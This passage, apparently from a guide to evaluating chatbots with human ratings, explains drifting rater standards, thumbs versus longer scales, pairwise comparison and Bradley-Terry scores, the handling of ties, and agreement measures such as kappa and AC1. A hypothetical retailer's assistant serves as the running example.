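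Chen and colleagues used about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Voters had apparently become harder to satisfy, but still judged the same models to be better.

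Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting does not explain the rise. New voters also arrived with higher standards. In their first recorded vote, each month's newcomers were 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to choose "both are bad" on the same pair. Votes that followed an encounter with a strong model were no harsher than others. This fits the idea that people's standards rise through long experience with AI better than the idea that they jump after each impressive answer.

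The rise may have other explanations. People may have asked harder questions as time went on, which is difficult to check because the records do not include the text of the requests. But the rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-message requests in English, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the subject and difficulty of requests. They also tracked voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters may also have started to notice more flaws instead of raising their thresholds. In the model, that lowers q rather than raising t, but the clicks look the same. Chen and colleagues count both changes as becoming pickier.

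A thumbs-up rate tracked over time can make an unchanged assistant appear to get worse and an improving one appear to stand still. Models on Chatbot Arena improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

To correct for changing standards, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

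The retailer could do something similar by saving a set of old replies and mixing them into every month's batch. Suppose the thumbs-up rate for these replies falls from 73% to 62%. The replies have not changed, so the raters' thresholds must have risen by about half a unit. If the assistant's new replies get 73% this month, they would have got about 82% under the earlier thresholds.

### Two buttons or a longer scale

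A five-point scale has four thresholds, one between each pair of adjacent ratings, while thumbs have only one. The extra thresholds can reduce the ceiling effect. If the threshold between four and five is at a quality of q = 3, then raising q from 3 to 4 increases the share of fives among the fours and fives from 50% to 73%. With thumbs, an answer at either quality would get almost nothing but thumbs up.

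Raters do not always use the full range of a longer scale. In the OpenAI summary ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, most raters gave many scores of 7 and few low scores, especially for accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the upper levels apart. A longer scale also allows habits that thumbs don't, such as staying near the middle, and raters can disagree about each threshold between scores.

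Two studies from 2026 seem to have found opposite results on whether people agree with each other more when they have two options or several. Both measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, had two people judge whether an intervention had corrected a model's answers to 25 prompts. With five labels, which included partial corrections and answers that had got worse, the two people agreed on 68% of the answers and kappa was 0.54. When the researchers reduced the labels to "corrected" and "not corrected", agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.68. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.45 for the five labels, but the abstract and the main results give 0.54.)

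Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, report the reverse. Two of them labelled 1,909 sentences from chatbot replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.624 on the type of praise in a sentence, if any, and 0.750 on its strength, rated on a seven-point scale. The paper describes the lower figure inconsistently, as agreement on a choice among four categories in the main text and on a choice between praise and no praise in an appendix.

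These results conflict less than they seem to. Merging five labels into two can never lower the percentage of agreement, because two people who chose the same label out of five will still agree after the merge. The rise from 68% to 84% is therefore partly a mathematical effect of merging, and nobody in the study was asked to choose between two labels. Vennemeyer's raters picked the strongest and weakest praise from four sentences at a time, rather than scoring each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted these choices into scores.

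A plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a four against a five counts as much as a one against a five. A weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less. In the common quadratic version, a one-step disagreement on a five-point scale counts a sixteenth as much as a four-step one. With two options, all disagreements are the same size, so plain and weighted kappa give the same result.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports both a weighted and a plain kappa for the same ratings. Two people judged how far 95 passages leaned politically, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level 62% of the time and were within one level of each other 89.5% of the time. The weighted kappa was 0.60 and the plain kappa 0.44, a difference of 0.16 that comes entirely from the formula. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a weighted kappa for strength and a plain one for type, and their figures differ by only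 0.13, so the formula alone could account for the apparent advantage of the longer scale. Davide and Collovà appear to have used a plain kappa throughout, which is harsher on five labels than on two. For the same reason, *Autorubric* (2026) declines to judge whether its average of weighted and plain kappas is high or low.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a larger gap among five people who rated a chatbot's answers for sycophancy. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for whether an answer was sycophantic and 0.21 for how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5. If the second figure is also a plain kappa, as its description suggests, part of the gap again comes from the formula. The raters were not independent of the paper's author, and they judged only 73 different answers.

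*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales more directly by having the same twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on each one. The reliability of the group's average score was 0.957 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.941 from 0 to 10 and 0.953 from 0 to 100, where 1 is perfect. The range of the scale hardly affected reliability, perhaps because raters could give fractional scores such as 3.7 even on the shortest scale. Averaging twelve people's scores also hides a lot of individual disagreement. The experiment did not include thumbs, but Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which finer scales made human ratings of language more consistent than coarse or two-option scales did.

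The evidence does not favour one scale for every purpose, and the best choice may depend on what raters are judging. After a pilot, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used two options for whether a chatbot's turn was reasonable, three levels for how well its style matched a human's, and five for how close it was in meaning. Participants had found five levels of style confusing. The retailer could use a thumb up or down for whether a reply matches the returns policy, and a short scale for how friendly it sounds.

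## Choosing between two answers, and why the winner can change

A rater who picks the better of two answers does not have to decide whether either one is good enough. A strict rater and a lenient one can therefore agree on the winner even if one would give it a thumbs down and the other a thumbs up. But the result still depends on how people count ties, the order in which raters see the answers, and sometimes whether they compare the answers or rate them one at a time.

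### From choices to scores

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone modelled how people choose between two things. He assumed that the perceived quality of each varies from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution, and that a person picks whichever seems better at that moment. In the simplest version, the two perceptions vary independently and by the same amount. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and one thing seems one unit better on average, people choose it about 76% of the time.

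Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a slightly different curve in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952). In the notation of the threshold model, where q is the perceived quality of an answer, their formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units better wins 88%. After rescaling, the Thurstone curve is so similar that the choice between the two models rarely matters, but Bradley-Terry is easier to calculate with.

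To rank several models, a computer searches for the quality scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does not need direct comparisons between every pair of models. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time.

Public leaderboards usually present the results on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the ranking software behind the site once called Chatbot Arena, includes an example fitted to votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1,061. With that 63-point gap, Pro should beat Flash only about 59% of the time.

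### Why strictness drops out

The threshold model from the previous section leads to the same formula. Suppose a rater with threshold t rates answers A and B separately, giving a thumbs up with probability pA for A and pB for B. The odds of a thumbs up are exp(qA − t) for A and exp(qB − t) for B.

If exactly one answer gets a thumbs up, the rater has either approved of B and rejected A, or approved of A and rejected B. The chances are:

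only B gets a thumbs up: pB × (1 − pA)

only A gets a thumbs up: pA × (1 − pB)

Dividing the chance for B by the chance for A gives the odds for B divided by the odds for A:

exp(qB − t) / exp(qA − t) = exp(qB − qA)

When exactly one of the two answers gets a thumbs up, the chance that it is B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(qB − qA))). This chance doesn't depend on how strict the rater is, because the threshold cancels out.

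As a check, the table shows what the model predicts if a lenient rater and a strict rater each judge 1,000 pairs of answers, where answer A has a quality of 0 and answer B has a quality of 1.

| | Lenient rater (t = −1) | Strict rater (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both get a thumbs up | 644 | 134 |
| Only B gets a thumbs up | 237 | 366 |
| Only A gets a thumbs up | 87 | 134 |
| Both get a thumbs down | 32 | 366 |
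| B's share when only one gets a thumbs up | 73% | 73% |

The two raters differ greatly in how many answers they find acceptable, but each favours B in 73% of the pairs where they give one answer a thumbs up and the other a thumbs down. The invented retailer can make the same comparison even if it only collects thumbs, as long as the same people rate the old and new assistants' replies to the same questions. It can set aside the pairs where both replies got the same rating and count how often each assistant got the thumbs up in the rest.

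Votes on Chatbot Arena give some evidence that relative judgements are steadier. The rise in "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found was matched by a fall in votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed about the same. Over more than seven months in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. Among the votes that picked a winner, the 95% interval for the total change in the stronger model's share was −1.9 to 1.9 points.

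The relative judgements were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point by 9.4 points from its starting level, but there were few votes then, and they covered only a few early models.

The cancellation also assumes, like the threshold model itself, that all raters judge the same quality.

### What a comparison leaves out

A simple choice between A and B removes the threshold, so it doesn't record whether the rater would reject both answers. In the table, the strict rater would reject both in 366 pairs and the lenient rater in 32.

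The Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation. Adding ten to every model's score doesn't change the predictions, so no point on the scale marks where answers become acceptable. The model at the top of a leaderboard may give excellent answers or merely better ones than the other models.

A single choice also doesn't record how much better the winner was. With many choices, the retailer can estimate the gap in quality, since an 88% win rate implies a larger gap than 73%. But the win rate measures how consistently people prefer one answer, which may not match how much the difference matters. If two replies are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone may choose the one without it. A dangerous error that few raters notice could produce a much smaller gap.

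Buttons such as "slightly better" and "much better" recover some of this information. In the evaluations described in *Command A* (2025), annotators at the AI company Cohere could mark either answer as slightly or much better, or declare a tie. Counting strong preferences differently from weak ones did not change the models' ranking, but the extra options helped annotators feel confident in their choices.

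### Ties and "both are bad"

A tie button brings back a personal threshold, because each rater has to decide how large a difference must be before picking a winner. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a language model's choices with those of three volunteers, who each judged about 100 pairs in their native language. When neither the model nor the volunteer declared a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Much of their disagreement was about when to declare a tie.

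Ties are too common to ignore. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", for a similar total of 35.7%.

The site, now called Arena, still ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, according to its *FAQ*. It counts only votes that people cast before they see the models' names. The basic formula allows only a win or a loss, so anyone who uses it must decide how to count ties and "both are bad" votes. According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena treated a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which moves their scores closer together. Early code from the site, which ehalit quoted in the online discussion *Human level representation?*, gave each model half a point for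 either a tie or a "both are bad" vote. The FAQ does not cover how Arena scores these votes today.

Under the half-point rule, a hundred votes that both answers are bad have the same effect as a hundred votes that they are equally good. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same kind of data for researchers, gives half a point for a tie but nothing for "both are bad". This keeps some record of the rejections, but a rejected answer gets the same score as one that lost to a better answer. The simplest solution is to keep the categories separate. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners with no preference could choose between "Both Good" and "Both Bad".

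Even an ordinary tie may not mean that two models are equally capable. Tang and colleagues left ties out when updating the models' scores, then used the scores to predict later votes, including ties. Accuracy improved by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the scoring system, whereas leaving out the same number of random votes made almost no difference. The improvement is small. In one dataset, accuracy under the Elo system rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

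A likely reason is that many draws are due to the kind of request. Tang and colleagues had a language model label 3,000 requests and found that draws were 37% more likely for the easiest ones and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores made little difference to how often they drew. If two assistants give the correct opening hours, a tie doesn't help much in judging which one handles a difficult return better.

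Ignoring ties when calculating a win rate can cause a different problem. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three models and two requests. Each request has one good answer and one bad answer, and each model gives the good one with a fixed probability. The last three columns show the models' average scores against each other under different rules.

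| Model | Good answers to request 1 | Good answers to request 2 | Outright wins, separate randomness | Outright wins, shared randomness | Ties count as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

Model 1 gives the most good answers overall, but it comes last when each model generates its answers separately and only outright wins count. Outright wins are easiest to get on request 1, where every model often fails, and model 3 does best there. If the models share the same random numbers, model 1 comes first. Counting ties as half a win also puts model 1 first, with or without shared randomness, because the score then depends only on how often each model gives a good answer. This gives the retailer a good reason to count ties as half a win when calculating win rates, while reporting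 separately how often both replies were bad.

### Order, circular preferences and the number of comparisons

Raters may favour an answer because of its position on the screen. Suppose being on the left adds 0.4 to an answer's perceived quality. If two answers are equally good, the one on the left will win about 60% of the time. A retailer that always put its new assistant's answers on the left could mistake this advantage for an improvement.

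Researchers usually shuffle the order of the answers, as Cohere did, so that each model gets the better position about equally often. If the judge is a language model, they can also ask it twice, with the answers swapped, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Asking twice works less well with people, who may remember their first choice.

A group's preferences can also be circular. Suppose three raters compare three replies to the shopper. One rater cares most about accuracy and ranks them X, Y, Z. Another cares most about tone and ranks them Y, Z, X. The third looks for a clear next step and ranks them Z, X, Y. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. No reply is the best, even though each rater has a consistent ranking. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three replies the same quality and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, even though two of the three raters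 agree on each pair.

One person's choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that human annotators' choices did not always form a consistent order, and that the problem was worse on a harder set of complex, high-quality answers.

A single score per model can predict votes poorly even when preferences don't form a circle. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the plain Bradley-Terry model predicts Arena votes less well when the two models are related, such as different versions or sizes from the same laboratory. Adjusting for these relationships improved predictions 4 to 20 times as much for votes between related models as for votes overall. A retailer choosing between two versions of one model should therefore compare them directly, because their leaderboard scores may predict the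 result poorly.

The number of comparisons the retailer needs depends on the gap it hopes to detect. By the earlier rule of thumb that a difference should be at least twice its standard error, about 15 comparisons are enough to distinguish an expected win rate of 73% from 50%. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the same number is enough whether the replies have qualities of 0 and 1 or of 3 and 4. Comparisons therefore avoid the ceiling effect, which made the difference between 3 and 4 so much harder to detect with thumbs. But small gaps still require many comparisons: about 400 for a win rate of 55% and 2,500 for 52%.

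Comparing many models takes more work because n models make n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, and 46 models make 1,035. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explores ways to rank models with fewer comparisons, using 46 models from a collection of 140,000 human votes. Leaderboards can skip some pairs because the formula links models through shared opponents.

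The resulting ranks are often less certain than they look. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, based on the confidence intervals around all the scores, and treats models as tied if their spreads overlap. Grok 4 came third in the July 2025 example, but its interval overlaps with so many others that its rank spread among the ten models listed would run from second to eighth.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

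If each answer has a fixed quality, the one with the higher rating should also win a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with replies written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They recruited 26 workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen scored 1,000 replies from 1 to 7, one at a time. The other thirteen saw the same replies in 500 pairs and picked the better reply in each or called the two equal. Four workers judged each reply or pair, and both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

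Bansal and colleagues combined the judgements of three workers per item and turned the scores into preferences, so that a reply with a five beat one with a four. The scores and the direct choices matched for 40.6% of pairs. For 45.0%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and for 14.2% they produced opposite winners. Most of the roughly 60% disagreement that the paper emphasises therefore involved a tie. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

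People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority choice of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting a case as half when only one side called the replies equal. Under the same rule, scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time, which is the 40.6% that matched plus half of the 45.0% where only one method rated the replies equal. By this measure, changing the method caused no more disagreement than changing the person.

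Some of the disagreement may still come from the method, because the figure for scores and choices compares two groups of three workers, whose combined judgements should be steadier than those of a single worker. But different people did the scoring and the choosing, so the disagreement may also come from differences between the groups. A 40.6% match is not much better than chance, since preferences with the same mix of ties and winners would match about 33% of the time at random.

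Bansal and colleagues also had the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 42,000 pairs with both methods. Its scores and choices matched for 42% of pairs and gave opposite winners for 9%. Differences between people cannot explain these mismatches, because one model made all the judgements.

In another test, people saw both replies side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different preference from the scores given to replies one at a time. A side-by-side score may therefore mean something different from a score for a reply on its own, although ordinary disagreement probably explains some of the difference here too.

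When scoring and choosing gave different results, the two replies tended to be similar in quality, so a small change in what the rater noticed could change the result. In one example, the people choosing between two replies preferred the one with denser content and found the other dull, while the people scoring them marked the dense reply down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people scored dense replies higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. The comments suggest that people may look for different things in each task, but they don't establish what changes.

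Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the method affects which model seems best after training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its pairwise choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 replies and each reward model selected the one it ranked highest. People judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both methods.

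Each method of evaluation favoured the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. When people chose between two replies, randomly selected Alpaca replies had a win rate of 33.9% against DaVinci-003. Selecting replies with a reward model trained on scores raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. The order reversed when people scored each reply separately. The reward model trained on scores then improved the win rate by 5.0 points, and the one trained on choices improved it by 4.3.

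The evidence is much stronger for the comparisons than for the scores. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to about two percentage points, so a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance. A cautious reading is that training on choices helped considerably when people evaluated by choosing, but that this advantage disappeared when they evaluated by scoring. This is still a problem for developers, who might train and evaluate with the same method and see a gain that other raters would not notice.

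More recent work has not settled how much of this is due to the method. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports one study in which people scored 50 pairs of texts and another in which people chose directly between the texts in 30 pairs. The studies had different purposes and were analyzed separately, so they do not test whether scoring and choosing lead to the same preferences. A better test would have the same people judge the same answers with both methods, then repeat each method to measure how often a person's judgments change.

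### Six methods at Fraunhofer

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested a wider range of methods at Fraunhofer IIS. They had four models answer a question about a page from the institute's internal website, and chose one good and one poor answer from each model. Twenty people judged these eight texts, most of them on ten criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability. Each person used one of four methods:

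- scoring each text on a five-point scale
- answering yes, no or "I don't know" to whether each text met a criterion
- choosing the better text in each of the 28 possible pairs
- choosing the best and the worst from groups of four, on only two of the ten criteria (honesty and comprehensibility)

The two remaining methods, written comments and interviews, accompanied all of these.

GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral-7B last with every method, but the order of the models between them changed with the method. Llama 2 came second with three of the methods, and Luminous Base came second in the pairwise comparisons. GPT-4 did not write the best individual text, but both of its texts were fairly good, while the other models each had one that people rated much lower.

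| Method | Average time per person | Estimated cost of a full study of eight texts |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 26 minutes | €69 |
| Yes or no | 33 minutes | €1,044 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | €2,297 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the estimated number of participants. Popp and colleagues calculated that a reliable study would need 13 people for the five-point scale and 187 for pairwise comparisons. But they based these estimates on only five people per method, so they could change greatly with a larger sample. They also warn that five people are too few to compare the models, so the change in second place may be due to chance.

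The differences in time are easier to trust, although choosing the best and worst texts would probably have taken longer with all ten criteria. The participants' comments help explain why comparing pairs was so slow. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious, and some began to skim because the same texts kept coming back. A retailer with only two replies to each question would not have this problem because it would need only one comparison per question instead of 28. Two of the five people who answered yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true", which thumbs ratings also lack.

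### Irrelevant features

Putting two answers side by side makes differences easier to see, including ones that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features change a judgement. Their judges were four language models from the Llama and Qwen families, so the results may not apply to people.

In one study, researchers started with pairs of answers from a public benchmark and recorded which one each model judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style, without changing the facts or correcting any errors. When the judges chose between the two again, the rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases. When the judges scored each answer separately, the preference changed in only about 9%.

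A scale with few steps can hide small differences, which might explain some of its stability. Tripathi and colleagues addressed this concern in a second experiment. They wrote requests with three formatting rules that a computer could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When two answers followed every rule, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When asked to choose between the answers, the same judges declared a tie, which was the correct result under those rules, in only 2% to 7% of cases.

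The researchers then made some answers break one, two or all three rules. Both methods generally identified the better answer, especially when the other broke more rules. But when the rule-breaking answer also sounded more assertive, the pairwise choices became much less accurate, while separate scoring still detected the violations about as accurately as before.

The effect could also change a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on a language model's pairwise choices but moved less in a ranking based on scores.

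In contrast, language model judges in *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, graded more accurately when they saw and scored two responses together than when they saw one at a time. They were up to 18% better at identifying the preferred response. MENLO's judges scored each response, whereas Tripathi's had to name a winner or declare a tie. Seeing a second answer may help a judge use the scale, while having to pick a winner may lead it to treat trivial differences as important. How natural a response sounds is also partly a matter of style, unlike whether it follows a formatting rule.

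### Choosing a format

Pairwise comparison is most useful when the retailer has two good versions of its assistant and must decide which to release. Both versions might get a thumbs up for nearly every reply, so thumbs would show little difference between them. Comparisons also reduce the effect of strict and lenient raters, and of standards that rise over time. They work well for qualities that people can recognise but find hard to score, such as whether an apology sounds sincere. Bansal and colleagues give the example of scoring a poem in the style of Shakespeare, where few people could say what separates a five from a six.

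People can disagree often when they compare two close answers, as the 62.7% agreement in Bansal's study shows, and the participants at Fraunhofer found similar texts harder to compare. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes the common argument that comparisons produce higher agreement because the task is simpler, which is plausible when one answer is clearly better.

Absolute ratings are most useful when answers must meet a fixed standard. Before launching its new assistant, the retailer needs to know how often the assistant misstates the returns policy. A 73% win rate over the old assistant would not show this, because the old one might have been wrong half the time. Absolute ratings also suit live products, where users normally see one reply, and they take fewer judgments when a test has many candidates. Each rater can rate ten versions of a reply with ten ratings, but comparing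 every pair would take 45 choices.

The retailer can also use both formats. In Cohere's evaluations, annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, could then mark common faults, and finally chose the answer they preferred. The retailer could ask for a thumb up or down on whether each reply matches the policy, then ask which one sounds friendlier. But if it wants to compare these thumbs with ratings from its live product, it should collect some of them with only one reply on the screen, since seeing the second reply may change how people judge the first.

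## Measuring agreement between annotators

With any rating format, the retailer can check how reliable the ratings are by giving two annotators the same replies and counting how often they agree. But two people who click thumbs up on almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the replies, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings are reliable.

### Percent agreement and kappa

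Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two annotators give the same judgement. Suppose Ana and Ben rate two batches of 100 replies for the invented retailer. In a mostly good batch, they both click thumbs up on 85 replies and thumbs down on 5. In a mixed batch, they both click thumbs up on 45 and thumbs down on 45. They disagree about the other 10 replies in each batch, and each of them clicks thumbs up on five of those. Their percent agreement is 90% for both batches.

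The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how much the annotators agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance.

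Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator clicks thumbs up. In the mostly good batch, Ana and Ben each click thumbs up on 90% of the replies. If they clicked at random at that rate, both would click thumbs up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would click thumbs down 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of the replies. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the mixed batch, they also agree on 90%, but each clicks thumbs up on only half of the replies. Chance agreement is therefore 25% + 25% = 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

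### Why a high share of thumbs up lowers kappa

In the mostly good batch, chance agreement is 82%, which leaves 18 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. Ten disagreements remove more than half of those points. In the mixed batch, chance agreement is 50%, so ten disagreements remove only a fifth of the remaining 50 points. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, because kappa depends on how common each judgement is.

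The lower kappa also reflects a real difference in what the ratings are worth. In the mostly good batch, Ana clicks thumbs down on 10 replies and Ben agrees about 5 of them. In the mixed batch, she clicks thumbs down on 50 and he agrees about 45. When two annotators click thumbs down equally often, kappa gives this figure directly:

chance that one clicks thumbs down if the other did = down rate + kappa × up rate

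For the mostly good batch, that is 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.90 = 0.50.

Kappa can also fall because the assistant has improved. Suppose each annotator independently clicks the wrong thumb on 5% of replies, whether the reply is good or bad. Two such annotators agree on 90.5% of replies regardless of how many are good, but their kappa varies a lot with the share of good replies.

| Share of replies that are bad | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of thumbs down that are mistakes |
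|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 5% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 32% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 72% |

The annotators are equally careful in every row, so carelessness doesn't explain the falling kappa. The fall still matters to the retailer, because once only 2% of replies are bad, most of the thumbs down are given to good replies, and anyone who uses them to find faults will waste a lot of time.

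### The dispute over chance

Several other coefficients have the same form as kappa. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that such measures differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Bennett's S, from 1954, is the oldest that James describes. It assumes that people who guess choose every option equally often. When the only options are thumbs up and thumbs down, chance agreement is therefore always 50%, and S is 0.80 for both of Ana and Ben's batches.

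The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001. He reasoned that annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and he took lopsided ratings as a sign that they guessed little. For thumbs ratings, he calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of thumbs up. In the mostly good batch this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. In the mixed batch, chance agreement is 50% and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

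So kappa is lower for the mostly good batch than for the mixed one, while AC1 is higher. Another batch shows the weakness of AC1. Suppose Ana and Ben both click thumbs up on 90 replies and disagree on the other 10, again with each clicking thumbs down on five, so they never agree on a thumbs down.

| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch | No shared thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both click thumbs up | 85 | 45 | 90 |
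| Both click thumbs down | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Ben's agreement with Ana's thumbs down | 50% | 90% | 0% |

AC1 is highest for the batch in which the annotators never agree that a reply is bad. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use almost the same numbers to argue for a correction like kappa's. They calculate that if one of two labels applies 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% looks high but is slightly worse than chance.

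Researchers who use human ratings disagree about whether to rely on raw agreement or on chance-corrected measures such as kappa. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges, had three trained annotators rate each answer. It also reported how often all three agreed, which was 81%, because chance-corrected measures have known problems on lopsided data. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone's preferences, favours kappa. Two annotators judged whether 400 preferences were still valid in a new situation, and both answered yes every time. Agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%, which made the formula zero divided by zero. *PairPref* concludes that agreement on the dominant answer does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

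The retailer's choice of measure depends on how it will use the ratings. If it wants to know how often a second annotator would have changed the record, percent agreement is enough. If it wants to use thumbs down to find faulty replies, kappa better reveals disagreement about which replies are faulty, and the share of Ana's thumbs down that Ben also gave is easier to understand than kappa or AC1. AC1 should not be reported alone. It is safest to publish the number of replies on which both clicked up, both clicked down, only Ana clicked up and only Ben clicked up, since anyone can calculate the other figures from those counts. If the test batch contains very few bad replies, the retailer can add more to learn whether annotators recognise them, but it should not compare the resulting kappa with one from ordinary traffic.

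### Low kappas in real ratings

Haznitrama and Oh (2026) encountered the prevalence effect in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, when they asked native speakers to check translated film dialogue. Each item paired a translation with a yes-or-no requirement, such as whether it used the polite level of Korean speech. Three people rated a shared set of items in each of three languages. Haznitrama and Oh measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

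| Language | Percent agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.0% | 0.093 |
| Bengali | 68.6% | 0.125 |
| Korean | 77.2% | 0.280 |

Most annotators answered yes for 79% to 80% of the items, which puts chance agreement at about 67%. Haznitrama and Oh conclude that the low kappas come from this imbalance and are not evidence that people were answering at random.

That reading is fair but generous. By the formula for Ana and Ben, if an Indonesian annotator said that a translation failed a requirement, the chance that another annotator said so too was only about 27%, compared with about 20% if their answers had been unrelated. The Korean figure was better, at about 42%. AC1 would be roughly 0.54 to 0.66 for the three languages, which seems respectable even though people rarely agreed on a failure. Anyone using these ratings to find bad translations would need several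 annotators per item or a clearer task. The annotators had not seen the original messages, which probably made some items hard to judge.

### More annotators, missing ratings and scales

Fleiss' kappa counts agreement over every pair of annotators who rated an answer. If two of three people click thumbs up and the other clicks thumbs down, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is one third. The measure estimates chance agreement from everyone's ratings combined rather than from each annotator's ratings separately. Different annotators can rate different answers, but every answer needs the same number of ratings.

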